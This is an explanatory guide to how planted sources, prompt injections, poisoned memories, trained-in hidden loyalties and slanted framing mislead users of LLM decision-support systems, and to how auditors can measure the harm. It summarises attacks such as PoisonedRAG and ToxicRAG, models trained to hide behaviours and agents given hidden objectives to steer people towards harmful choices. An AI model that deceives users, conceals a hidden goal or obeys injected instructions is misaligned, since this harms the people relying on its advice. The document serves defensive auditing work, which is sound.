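# How manipulated evidence misleads users of LLM decision support, and how to audit for it

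## What an LLM decision-support system does and how its evidence can be changed

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. An LLM decision-support system uses such a model to gather or summarise evidence and recommend an option. It may suggest a diagnosis to a physician, a pair of headphones to a shopper or a financial product to an investor. The recommendation goes to a person or to a delegated agent, an AI system that decides on the person's behalf.

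A person or agent acting on a recommendation usually doesn't see all the material behind it, so whoever can change that material can change the decision. *The Illusion of Choice* reports an experiment that combined planted sources with hidden instructions to reframe them. The manipulation lowered decision accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. The operator (the organisation that deploys the system) may be the victim of such manipulation or responsible for it. Models also distort evidence when nobody has manipulated it.

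### From the question to the decision

Suppose a hospital has offers for infusion pumps from two suppliers, A and B, and a purchasing officer asks the hospital's decision-support system which one to choose. The system probably uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and the model answers from them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides RAG into six stages: outside sources, indexing, retrieval and ranking, assembly of the text for the model, generation of the answer, and delivery. The hospital's case adds one stage before these, the wording of the question, and one after them, the decision.

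Interference can start with the wording of the prompt. Many people copy their prompts from templates, and *LLM Whisperer* (2024) examines whether a template provider could bias a model's answers without arousing suspicion. Its example of a provider is GoDaddy, a web company that runs a prompt library for users of OpenAI's models. Such a provider needs to control only a few words in the prompt.

The next point of entry is the store of documents. Indexing software cuts contracts, recall notices, web pages and reviews into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that the search step can compare passages with questions by meaning. To use this route, an outsider must publish a page that the system will collect, that ranks well for the officer's question and that pushes the answer the way they want. Researchers have studied attacks by this route far more than defences against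 them. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues sorted, 42 cover attacks that begin before retrieval, while only 4 of 56 defence papers cover defences that work mainly at that point.

The search step then picks perhaps ten passages from thousands. These form the evidence set, the material the model is given for this one question. Whoever runs the search engine, marketplace or internal ranking controls this step, as does anyone who has tampered with it. A supplier has less control here. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, a study of AI shopping agents, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) similarly distinguish between the seller, who controls the text of a listing, and the platform, which controls the order of the options. The ranking step can bias a decision even if none of the stored documents is bad. For that reason, Usman (2026) argues in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility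 to Ranked Context* that an evaluation must cover the selector together with the model. An audit that gives the model a fixed set of documents cannot detect bias introduced by the ranking.

Before the model runs, the software combines the question and the passages with other text, including the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is usually hidden from users. The operator can write anything there, including an instruction to describe supplier A's late deliveries as temporary. An outsider cannot edit the system prompt but can put an instruction into a page that the system retrieves. If the model follows that instruction as though it came from the user or operator, this is called a prompt injection.

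The other text is saved memory, notes that the system keeps from earlier sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes several ways that outside content can end up in those notes. A web page may contain an explicit command to remember something. It may also state an invented fact, without a command, worded to fit the system's rules for saving notes. Repetition works too, because software that summarises a long session tends to treat a repeated claim as important. The system then supplies the note as trusted context, and *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that the bias lasts as long as the note does. A page that an assistant read in March could therefore affect the hospital's purchase in October, even after the page is gone.

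The model's preferences come from its training, so someone who supplies training data or adjusts the model afterwards can shape them without access to the hospital. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show that this is technically feasible. They trained 14 behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, into copies of an existing model, then trained the copies not to admit them. They did not test loyalty to a commercial supplier, but the method does not depend on the object of the loyalty.

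Finally, the model writes a summary with a recommendation, and the operator's software displays it. The operator can still remove source links or add a label. If the reader is a delegated agent, it has its own system prompt and memory, so the same kinds of interference can occur again before anyone places the order.

### Distortion without an adversary

The officer may receive a distorted picture even if every supplier, platform and operator is honest. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 media interviews and 1,000 product reviews. A classifier labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and reversals between positive and negative were rare. In 5.94%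 of cases, the summary was clearly more similar to the first third of the source than to the middle third. The models were small or old by today's standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the same method can be used to test them.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found that models also favour several paraphrases of one claim over independent sources that support it, although independent sources carry more information. In the hospital's case, five trade sites that reprint one press release could outweigh two separate clinical evaluations. Models show a related bias when they choose among providers of equivalent software tools. Of the seven models tested in *BiasBusters* (2025), some consistently favoured one provider and others favoured whichever was listed first. Repeated exposure to one provider during training strengthened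 the preference for it.

A system that distorts evidence can still be useful. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), people with self-reported medical training or clinical experience answered examination questions, first alone and then with a model's analysis. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of trials, averaged over eight models, a participant switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The paper attributes these reversals largely to wording. The evidence only partly supports this, because reversals were more common when the model's own answer was wrong (10.3% of initially correct answers, against 5.6% when the model was right). Wording is a more plausible explanation for the 19 cases where the model was right and the participant still switched to a wrong answer.

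### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Four different changes to the evidence can produce the same wrong recommendation. The table shows each change in the hospital example, assuming the two suppliers have equally good records.

| Change | Example | What a check of each text finds |
|---|---|---|
| False evidence | A planted review reports pump failures at supplier B that never happened | A false statement |
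| Instruction hidden in evidence | A product page contains text telling the model to recommend A | A command, even if every factual claim on the page is true |
| One-sided selection of true evidence | The evidence set holds B's recall notices and leaves out A's | Nothing wrong, until someone compares the set with the full store |
| Slanted description of true evidence | The summary reports that nine in ten of A's deliveries arrive on time and that one in ten of B's arrives late | Nothing false, until someone puts the two records side by side |

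Selective framing covers both one-sided selection and slanted description. Reframing refers only to slanted description. A poisoned document is one planted or altered to produce a chosen answer, whether through a false claim or a command.

These distinctions matter because a hidden command can have the opposite effect to a false review. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) reports that safety-trained Claude models recommended a brand less often when documents about it contained injections than when they did not. The penalty spread to unaltered documents about the same brand. An auditor who looks only for unexplained favour towards a supplier would miss this, and a rival could conceivably exploit it.

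A content filter can't catch one-sided selection, because no individual item needs to be removed. Usman drew sets of posts about remote work from one pool, in which the two sides were matched for strength and tone. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, recommended remote-first in every run when the set was balanced or leaned towards remote work, but switched to hybrid in 34 of 50 runs when the set leaned towards office work. Rearranging the same posts had no significant effect, so the mix of posts caused the change in this test.

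With slanted description, it is hard to establish that two wordings report the same fact. Buecheler and colleagues tested the pair "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which do report the same fact. Cheng and colleagues present 70% of patients improving and 30% experiencing adverse effects as identical data. Strictly, these are different facts, since a patient can fail to improve without any adverse effect, or improve while suffering one, so a physician who reacts differently to them may be reasoning well.

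These changes sometimes occur together. An operator's system prompt may instruct the model to slant its description of a poisoned document, as in *The Illusion of Choice*. The auditor then has to record how the evidence changed separately from what caused the change.

### Why a changed answer is not proof

If supplier A recalls its pumps on Monday, the system's recommendation on Tuesday should change, because the purpose of retrieval is to let the system respond to relevant evidence. Usman therefore treats the size of a shift as a measure of influence, which doesn't show whether the new answer is worse. A sales claim that 10,000 customers chose a product also carries some information if it is true, and Buecheler and colleagues caution that an agent's response to it does not by itself show an irrational bias.

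An unchanged answer also proves little. In Usman's matched tests, the model Gemma 4-e4b chose hybrid work in all 300 trials, whichever way the posts leaned. The model may be robust, or it may have a default answer that no evidence would change. A hospital would not want such a default in a system that reads recall notices.

To call a shift harmful, an auditor needs something to compare it with. The most reliable comparison is ground truth, an answer known to be correct. Experimenters can build it into an artificial task, but a hospital may learn which supplier was better only after a year of deliveries, if ever. Without ground truth, the auditor can make a clean comparison by asking the same system the same question with the suspect document, instruction or memory removed or reversed. The choice of comparison affects the result. Usman found that, across seven models, even a balanced dossier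 moved average decisions by 0.117 to 0.483 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with decisions made on no evidence. Using those no-evidence decisions as the baseline would therefore count the ordinary effect of reading documents as manipulation.

The remaining option is to state a standard of balance. The hospital might require every summary to give both suppliers' prices, recalls and late deliveries in the same units. Such a standard is a choice, and the auditor should defend it openly. Alessa and colleagues, for instance, assume that a summary should keep the sentiment of its source and not favour one part of it. That assumption is reasonable when the source is an interview, but less so when it is a report that puts its main findings first.

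### What an auditor can reach

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on how much of the system the auditor can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds the operator's logs, system prompts, document store and records of an agent's actions. White-box access adds the model's training data and its weights, which are the numbers set during training.

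An auditor who sees only the system's answers can repeat a question, vary its wording and count how often the recommendation changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this level of access as the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. But Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) object in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such access prevents auditors from studying components separately. The hospital's auditor could show that the system leans towards supplier A, but not whether the ranking, the system prompt or the model is responsible. With logs and prompts, the auditor can reconstruct the evidence set, remove one item and run the question again. With weights and training data, the auditor may be able to trace a preference to the examples that produced it.

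Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented incident in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, which has the assistant's logs, finds that a suspect entry in the document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The model's provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. An outside regulator can show that the steering occurred but not what caused it, and learns that the provider has already updated the model. The firm reaches its conclusion with medium confidence, the provider with high confidence and the regulator with low confidence.

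More access does not necessarily make an audit better. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, an automated investigator found hidden behaviours most often with tools that vary prompts on a large scale, and less often with tools that inspect the model's internals. Some of the prompting tools needed more access than an ordinary chat window gives, such as the ability to write the opening words of the model's reply. Terms for types of access also vary between authors. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" for documentation, data and deployment details. Anyone judging an audit should ask for a list of the materials the auditor had.

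### The order of an audit

The auditor first chooses the outcome measure, before looking at any results. For the hospital, it could be the share of correct choices on test cases or the share of runs that recommend A. Simple choice rates can hide differences in how strongly cues influence an agent. Buecheler and colleagues found six sales cues that each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices. When they raised the price of the promoted product until agents chose it only half the time, the premiums ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Choice rates can also make a biased agent look indifferent, because an agent that always picks the first option scores 50% once the auditor alternates the order.

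The auditor should next inspect the sources and instructions, saving copies before running any tests. Document stores and memories change, and the exact text given to the model is usually lost unless the operator logged it. If the system prompt or a retrieved page contains an instruction to favour A, reading it may settle the matter immediately.

The auditor chooses a clean comparison or standard before testing begins. Usman recommends starting with short tests that use small evidence sets favouring opposite options. Because short tests miss some real effects, heRecommends then running the full system on the decisions that shifted and on a sample of those that did not. Once a test shows a bias, the auditor traces it by removing or replacing documents, instructions and memories one at a time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun insist that the auditor also consider whether the system gave a harmful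 answer without being attacked.

The auditor examines the model last because this requires the access auditors are least likely to have, and even methods that inspect its internals give indications of cause without automatically proving it. The auditor should still ask the provider for the model's version and records early, because a later update can leave the auditor with a different model from the one that advised the hospital.

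## Measuring whether people and agents decide worse

A manipulated recommendation does harm if the person or agent relying on it decides worse than they would have otherwise. An auditor can test for this by randomly assigning participants to a neutral or a manipulated system and having them make decisions with known right answers. Several experiments of this general kind have found large effects on people, but some measured preferences or trust, which don't show whether people decided correctly.

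### Decisions with a known right answer

The test needs decisions that are hard enough for advice to matter but still have an answer nobody can dispute. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, achieved this with a choice between two index funds. Their participants first decided how much of a fixed income to pay into a fund each period. They then chose between two providers whose funds track the same index. Each provider takes a commission β out of every payment and, at the end, a share α of the accumulated value. Someone who pays in an amount x each period can finally withdraw

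(x − β) × (1 − α) × G

where G depends only on how the index moved. Both funds track the same index, so G is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. The better provider is the one with the larger value of (x − β)(1 − α), whatever the market does and however the participant feels about risk.

Some invented fees show why people find this difficult. Suppose provider A charges a commission of 1 and a final fee of 3%, and provider B charges a commission of 3 and a final fee of 1%. For someone who pays in 50 each period, the formula gives 49 × 0.97 = 47.53 for A and 47 × 0.99 = 46.53 for B, so A is better. For someone who pays in 200, it gives 193.03 for A and 195.03 for B, so B is better. The two providers tie at 100. Few people would see at a glance which provider is better, so advice can help or mislead them, but the experimenter can score every choice by arithmetic.

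The hospital buying infusion pumps could build similar cases with invented suppliers. It would set a rule, such as choosing the pump with the lowest five-year cost among those without an unresolved safety recall. It would then write the records so that one supplier wins under that rule, and tell participants the rule. If participants didn't know the rule, an officer who values fast delivery over a low price could be marked wrong for a choice that is right by their own standard.

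With invented cases, officers can't draw on what they know about real suppliers, which might protect them from being misled. The auditor can add some past purchases with known outcomes, but a single outcome partly reflects luck, since a supplier with the better record can still have a bad year.

### Who gets which system

People who choose to consult an AI system probably differ from people who don't, so the auditor should assign participants at random. The neutral and manipulated groups should see the same questions, model and interface. Otherwise a difference in accuracy could come from something other than the manipulation.

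A group that gets no advice is also worth including, because it shows whether the system helps at all. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes a test with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US that included such a group. Of the other participants, some had to click to get AI advice, some saw it by default and some received advice that encouraged them to reflect. The effect depended on the AI's design and on the bias each scenario tested, so an audit should use the interface that the operator deploys.

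Greubel and colleagues also randomly chose which provider their chatbot promoted, so it sometimes pushed people towards the better fund and sometimes towards the worse one. This lets the experimenter measure influence separately from harm. If a chatbot only ever promotes the worse option, the experimenter can't easily tell whether participants followed its advice or were confused by a long conversation. The hospital's auditor should likewise vary which supplier is better, which one the manipulation favours and which one appears first.

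The number of participants limits how small an effect a test can detect. An auditor needs roughly 350 people in each group, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% at the conventional 5% significance level. About a dozen per group would be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 30%. A small test that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence against moderate harm. Asking each person to make more decisions helps, but less than getting the same number of extra decisions from new people, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

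Repeating a test is easy with agents and can give a false sense of certainty. A thousand runs of one model show how that model behaves on those questions, but provide little evidence about agents in general. This matters for a paper that compares "people" with "agents", though not for a hospital testing its own agent.

### Four separate scores

Accuracy is the share of correct choices, and the effect of the manipulation is the difference in accuracy between the groups. The auditor should always report the starting accuracy too. A drop of 28 percentage points from 90% leaves an agent making 62% of choices correctly, but the same drop from 60% leaves it at 32%, which is worse than a coin toss between two options.

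Confidence needs its own score because it affects whether anyone checks the decision. The auditor can ask participants for the probability that their choice is right and compare the average with their accuracy. Suppose officers in the manipulated group are right 40% of the time but report 80% confidence. They have made more mistakes and are unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

To score recognition, the auditor asks participants in both groups whether they think the system was manipulated. The neutral group's answers give the false-positive rate, the share of unmanipulated cases that people call manipulated. The auditor should ask this after participants have made their decision, because the question itself warns them about manipulation.

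A high recognition rate may only mean that someone is quick to suspect everything. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the general readiness to raise an alarm. It measures the ability as

d′ = z(recognition rate) − z(false-positive rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who flags 60% of manipulated systems and 30% of neutral ones has a d′ of 0.78. A reviewer who flags 90% and 70% has a d′ of 0.76. The more suspicious reviewer catches half as many manipulated systems again, but is no better at telling them from neutral ones.

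Correction is the share of participants who abandon a wrong choice once they receive new, accurate evidence. This score has a similar weakness, because a participant who always believes the latest message gets a perfect score. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) therefore uses signal detection theory to test whether AI agents under pressure from users can accept valid corrections while resisting manipulation. It cites earlier work in which the question "Are you sure?" alone made ten language models abandon correct answers. One of its own tests uses a customer-support agent that may change an account only when a system message confirms the user's identity, so it is clear when the agent should give way.

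For the hospital, one test in a matching pair could use a genuine recall notice about supplier A's pump, and the other could use an unsupported email from supplier A claiming that the recall is over. A good officer or agent changes the decision in response to the notice but not the email.

A test that ends with the first decision would miss differences in how quickly people recover from manipulative framing. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports a controlled study of 120 people that measured recovery separately from the immediate effect of the framing. Appeals to authority affected people most, and people recovered from them most slowly.

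### Accuracy when retrieval and instructions are both manipulated

*The Illusion of Choice*, a 2026 workshop paper by Choi, Ali, Czarnecki and Shi, comes closest to the hospital's situation. They built an artificial decision environment with a known ground truth and gave human participants and delegated agents either a neutral RAG system or one with both poisoned sources and a reframing system prompt.

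The largest falls in accuracy that the abstract reports are 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents, so an auditor shouldn't use these figures as averages. The paper describes the work as an initial study.

Because the poisoned sources and the system prompt acted together, the comparison with a neutral system can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require two more groups, one with only the poisoned sources and one with only the prompt. If the prompt causes most of the harm, a hospital that screens its documents is still exposed to manipulation by its software vendor.

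The smaller fall for agents doesn't show that delegation is safer in general. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) adapted a human decision task and tested leading models with preselected defaults, suggestions, highlighted information and nudges calculated from a model of human choice. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, a 2025 paper on this kind of task, found that models' choices differed unpredictably from human choices and that the models responded too strongly to nudges. Standard remedies did not eliminate these differences. An agent might therefore resist a slanted summary better than a person does and still follow a preselected option that a person would ignore.

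In *The Illusion of Choice*, agents were more likely than people to correct their initial decisions after new evidence (93% vs. 40%). This is encouraging if the new evidence is sound, but it would be a weakness if an attacker supplied it, and you can't tell which from a correction score alone. The figure for people is more clearly worrying, since it suggests that many would stick with a bad choice after the hospital had sent them a correction.

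People and agents were both poor at recognising manipulation. Even after disclosure, only 60% of people in the manipulated condition recognised it. The false-positive rate on neutral systems was 30% for people and 48% for agents, so an agent's warnings would be of little use unless manipulation were common.

### How much a suspicion is worth

How often a user's suspicion is correct depends on how common manipulation is. If 1,000 users each have a different system and 5% of the systems are manipulated, 50 users have a manipulated system and 950 have a neutral one. Of the 50, 60% (30 users) become suspicious correctly, and of the 950, 30% (285 users) become suspicious wrongly. Only 30 of the 315 suspicions, or about 9.5%, are correct.

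The 5% is an assumption chosen for the example. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| Share of systems manipulated | Chance that a suspicious user is right | Chance of manipulation if the user is not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 36.4% |

Users are twice as likely to suspect a manipulated system as a neutral one, so a suspicion doubles the odds of manipulation. If 5% of systems are manipulated, the odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19. For half of users' suspicions to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 30% to about 3% with recognition unchanged. Better recognition alone would not be enough. Even if agents recognised every manipulated system, fewer than 10% of their alarms would be correct at their false-positive rate of 48%.

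These calculations make the large assumption that experimental rates hold in ordinary use. People given no disclosure would probably recognise manipulation less often, and might also raise fewer false alarms. The rates could also differ for a cruder or subtler manipulation than the one Choi and colleagues used.

An operator with many users can still learn something from their suspicions. If the rates held, about 60 of every 100 users would suspect a manipulated system and about 30 would suspect a neutral one. The operator could detect that difference by surveying all users, but not by counting complaints, because complaints don't show how many users suspected nothing. The survey also needs a baseline from a comparable system, since some topics make people more suspicious than others.

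### Advisers with a hidden objective

A manipulator can also give the model a goal instead of tampering with the documents. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents built on GPT-4o (released in 2024). The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative agent had a hidden objective that awarded 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best option. The strategy-enhanced agent had the same objective and a list of established psychological tactics.

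Each participant worked through three hypothetical situations, either purchases (a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication or a clothes shop) or emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend or criticism at work). Every situation had four options, one designed to be best and three to be harmful. One harmful purchase, for example, looked cheap but required a subscription that eventually exceeded the budget. Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to the agent for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

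| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Strategy-enhanced agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These rates imply that the odds of a harmful move were about 4.0 times as high with the manipulative agent as with the neutral one for purchases, and about 5.0 times as high for emotional problems. For the strategy-enhanced agent, the ratios are about 3.7 and 4.8. All these ratios are rough because they treat each participant's three answers as independent. The paper's abstract gives different rates for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one, which would reduce the odds ratio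 to about 3.0, but the effect sizes in the results section match the table.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were more susceptible in financial decisions, where 49.4% of all decisions moved in a harmful direction, against 32.2% for emotional problems. These figures include the neutral group, which also made more harmful moves in financial decisions. Compared with the neutral agent, the manipulative agent raised the share of harmful moves by about 33 percentage points for financial decisions and 30 for emotional problems. By odds ratio, the effect was larger for emotional problems, so the data don't clearly support a ranking of the two domains.

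More important for an audit, the psychological tactics made little difference to the choices. A hidden objective was enough to influence what people chose, so an auditor who searches the system prompt only for known manipulation tactics could miss a harmful instruction. The tactics may also have made the manipulation easier to spot. In their written comments on the purchases, 28.9% of people with the strategy-enhanced agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the manipulative agent and none for the neutral one.

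Nobody had asked these participants about manipulation, so their comments give only a lower limit on how many recognized it. *The Illusion of Choice*, by contrast, found a 30% false-positive rate. One possible explanation is that people raise many false alarms when asked to look for manipulation and very few otherwise, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

The study measured preferences in made-up situations, and participants had no money at stake. The researchers also decided which option was best. For the purchases, they used the stated needs and budget, which is fairly uncontroversial. For the emotional problems, they relied on research about coping, but a participant could reasonably disagree about how to treat a friend after a quarrel.

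Greubel and colleagues avoided both problems because participants made choices with real payments, and arithmetic determined which fund was better. When a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When the same chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points. This drop is stronger evidence of harm than a shift in ratings.

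They also compared the chatbot with people who earned a commission if the investor followed their advice. The chatbot had more influence than these advisers, by 9.9 points when it promoted the better fund and by 13.6 points when it promoted the worse one. Most of the advisers were not professionals. In an additional test with people who reported working as financial advisers, the gap was smaller, but the chatbot still had more influence.

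### Trust in wrong answers

A manipulator could instead change only the explanation that accompanies the recommendation. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) call this an adversarial explanation attack in *When AI Persuades*. The attacker chooses the style of the explanation so that users trust a wrong answer.

They measure success with the trust miscalibration gap. For one question and one style of explanation, this is

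ΔT = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign explanation

where users report their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. A positive gap means that people trust the wrong answer more than the right one. A gap of zero means that they trust both equally, and people who could spot every error would produce a large negative gap.

In the experiment, 205 people each saw 40 exam-style questions with an answer and an explanation written by the model Llama-3.3-70B. The answer was correct for 10 questions and wrong for 30. The explanations varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and presentation. For example, one might cite a journal article in a neutral tone, while another might flatter the reader.

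Average trust was 4.38 for wrong answers and 4.75 for correct ones, a gap of −0.37. Among ratings that participants said they based on the explanation, the averages were 4.53 and 4.59, a gap of −0.06 that was not statistically significant. The paper's text describes the gap as positive, but both gaps are negative by its own formula. The result is still troubling because a gap of −0.37 is very small on this scale, which means participants could barely tell wrong answers from right ones.

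The −0.06 gap covers about 65% of the ratings. It excludes those that participants based on their own knowledge, where trust fell from 5.76 for correct answers to 4.47 for wrong ones, so it leaves out many of the people best placed to notice an error. The overall gap of −0.37 is a better summary of the experiment.

The difference in trust between wrong and correct answers also varied widely by subject. People trusted wrong answers more than correct ones in biology, medicine and health (5.10 versus 4.76) and in business and management (5.07 versus 4.56). In mathematics and logic, they trusted wrong answers about one point less. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than correct ones, but on hard questions they trusted them 0.20 points more. This is a concern for a hospital buying medical equipment, which presumably consults the system when the choice is hard.

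Fan and colleagues also ranked combinations of styles. Those with the largest positive gaps usually had a neutral tone and cited sources, statistics or formulas. This pattern is plausible, but their design allows for 126 combinations, and with that many, some will rank near the top by chance.

A more basic limit of the experiment as a test of framing is that the answer changed along with the explanation. People saw a correct answer in the benign condition and a wrong one in the adversarial condition. To isolate the effect of framing, the auditor would show two groups the same wrong answer, with a plain explanation for one group and a persuasive explanation for the other.

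The main limitation of trust ratings is that they don't measure whether people would act on an answer. An auditor can't infer this from an average of 4.38, which is slightly above the middle of the scale. Fan and colleagues treat ratings of 1 to 3 as detected attacks, but a person may give a low rating because a correct answer surprises them. One alternative is to measure reliance through behaviour. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which people and language models allocate influence within a small human-AI team. The simplest method is to record people's choices before and after they see the advice, then score both against the right answer.

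### Whether warnings protect users

The available experiments give little support to warning users that the system can be wrong or biased, though many operators would like to deal with the problem this way. In *The Illusion of Choice*, 40% of people in the manipulated condition could not recognise the manipulation even with disclosure. Greubel and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, but its influence was statistically indistinguishable from that of the version presented as neutral. They cite a 2026 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which a persuasive chatbot increased the selection of sponsored products and an explicit sponsorship label did not significantly reduce the effect.

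These experiments tested different disclosures, and none of them shows that a better warning would fail. Telling people that a bank has an interest gives them a reason for doubt, but it doesn't help them work out which fund is cheaper. A warning that a summary leaves out supplier A's recall notices, with a link to the notices, would give the purchasing officer something to check. As a related measure, Fan and colleagues propose software that checks each citation and number in an explanation and labels it as verified or unverifiable, but they have not tested it.

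The main objection to warnings is that they may also reduce trust in sound advice. A test that warns only the users of a manipulated system can't detect this effect. The auditor needs to test both the neutral and the manipulated system with and without the warning, which takes four groups of users. If the warning lowers reliance on both systems equally, it has made people more cautious but no better at spotting manipulation. Usman's audit of ranked evidence includes a warning to the model itself, which would need the same kind of control.

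People could lose considerably by ignoring a model's advice. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, for example, participants did better with a model's analysis than without it. The results on index funds allow a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose that 95% of chatbots promote the better fund and 5% promote the worse one. Access to a chatbot then raises the share of correct choices by an average of 0.95 × 23.6 − 0.05 × 29.3, or about 21 percentage points. A warning that made everyone ignore the chatbot would eliminate this gain.

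A warning that made only suspicious people ignore the chatbot would do less damage. If 60% of users recognised a manipulated chatbot and 30% wrongly suspected a sound one, the average benefit would fall from about 21 points to 15. Users would be better off acting on their suspicions only if more than about 29% of chatbots were manipulated. This calculation combines figures from two unrelated experiments and assumes that suspicious people are otherwise the same as everyone else, so it illustrates the trade-off but can't show whether a warning would help users of a real system.

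Some evidence suggests that distrust doesn't spread quickly from one answer to the next. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, people trusted a correct answer equally, at 4.75, whether the previous answer had been right or wrong. Trust declined only slightly over the 40 questions, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. After ten low ratings in a row, people's next rating averaged about 2, but this may not mean that their trust collapsed, because people who are sceptical of everything are the most likely to produce such a run. Participants received no warning, so the experiment can't show how an explicit one would change their trust in correct answers.

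The trade-off improves if suspicious users check the evidence instead of rejecting the advice, because a false alarm then wastes only the time spent checking. An hour spent reading the original recall notices is worthwhile before a large purchase of infusion pumps, even if nine out of ten suspicions turn out to be wrong. But users would soon stop checking an assistant that answers hundreds of minor questions a day.

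## Planted documents in the sources

Checking a summary against its sources protects users only if the sources are sound. Suppose someone plants a false report about supplier B's pumps on a trade forum. A purchasing officer who follows the summary's link will find the report there, and software that checks citations will mark the citation as verified. The auditor therefore has to examine where the documents came from and who could have changed them.

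### Retrieval and influence

A planted document changes an answer only if the search step retrieves it and the model then accepts its claim. The chance that the false claim reaches the answer is

P(claim in answer) = P(retrieval) × P(claim in answer | retrieval)

where the last term counts only the runs in which the search step returned the document. If that happens in 60% of runs, and the model repeats the claim in half of those, the claim appears in 30% of all answers. Some published success rates give the whole product and others only the last term, so anyone reading an audit should ask which one it reports. Poisoned training data change the model itself, but a planted document leaves the model as it was, so removing the document usually removes the effect.

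Much of the research on planted documents starts from PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, credit it with the first systematic demonstration of the problem and report that it succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted passages per question. One part of each passage matched the question, and another stated the false answer as fact. An attacker without access to the search software could get the match by repeating the question in the passage, which leaves a visible trace.

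A planted document can be retrieved without misleading the model. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested passages of the PoisonedRAG type on medical examination questions, with GPT-4o writing the answers. The planted passages took all five places in the evidence set, yet accuracy stayed at 83–84%, about the same as with clean evidence. The paper still reports an attack success rate of 16–17% because it counts every wrong answer that follows the retrieval of a planted passage, whether or not the passage caused the error.

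### From several passages to one

The documents that Choi and colleagues wrote themselves did much more harm. They took an average of 3.9 to 4.8 of the five places, and accuracy fell to between 37% and 52%, depending on the search method. These documents state the wrong answer and dismiss the correct one as outdated. This dismissal may explain their effect, since it could lead the model to reject a correct answer found elsewhere in the evidence or learned in training.

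Other attacks use the same idea with a single document per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two predecessors. CorruptRAG labels the correct answer outdated, and AuthChain supplies a chain of evidence with signs of authority. The paper's own attack combines the two. Its document gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it and names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In the hospital's case, a page might say that a regulator recalled supplier A's pumps and that a later review cleared them. Real recalls do end, so the auditor can't dismiss such a page just because it follows this pattern and has to check the claim with the regulator.

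ToxicRAG put the false answer into 61% to 91% of responses across three sets of 100 questions and four small models. When each attack could plant only one document per question, it matched or beat the strongest earlier attack in every comparison, by up to 11 percentage points. These rates are weak evidence of how often a real search step would retrieve the planted document, but better evidence about the second condition. For one question set, the test collection held only 115 to 127 genuine passages out of an original 2.7 million, so the planted documents had few competitors.

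Choi and colleagues tested the first condition in a small live experiment. They published a profile of a fictional person on LinkedIn and Wikipedia, and both ChatGPT and Perplexity used it in their answers. Outsiders can therefore get false text into the evidence that commercial systems use. But the test can't show whether the false text would have outweighed correct sources, because no genuine page about this person existed.

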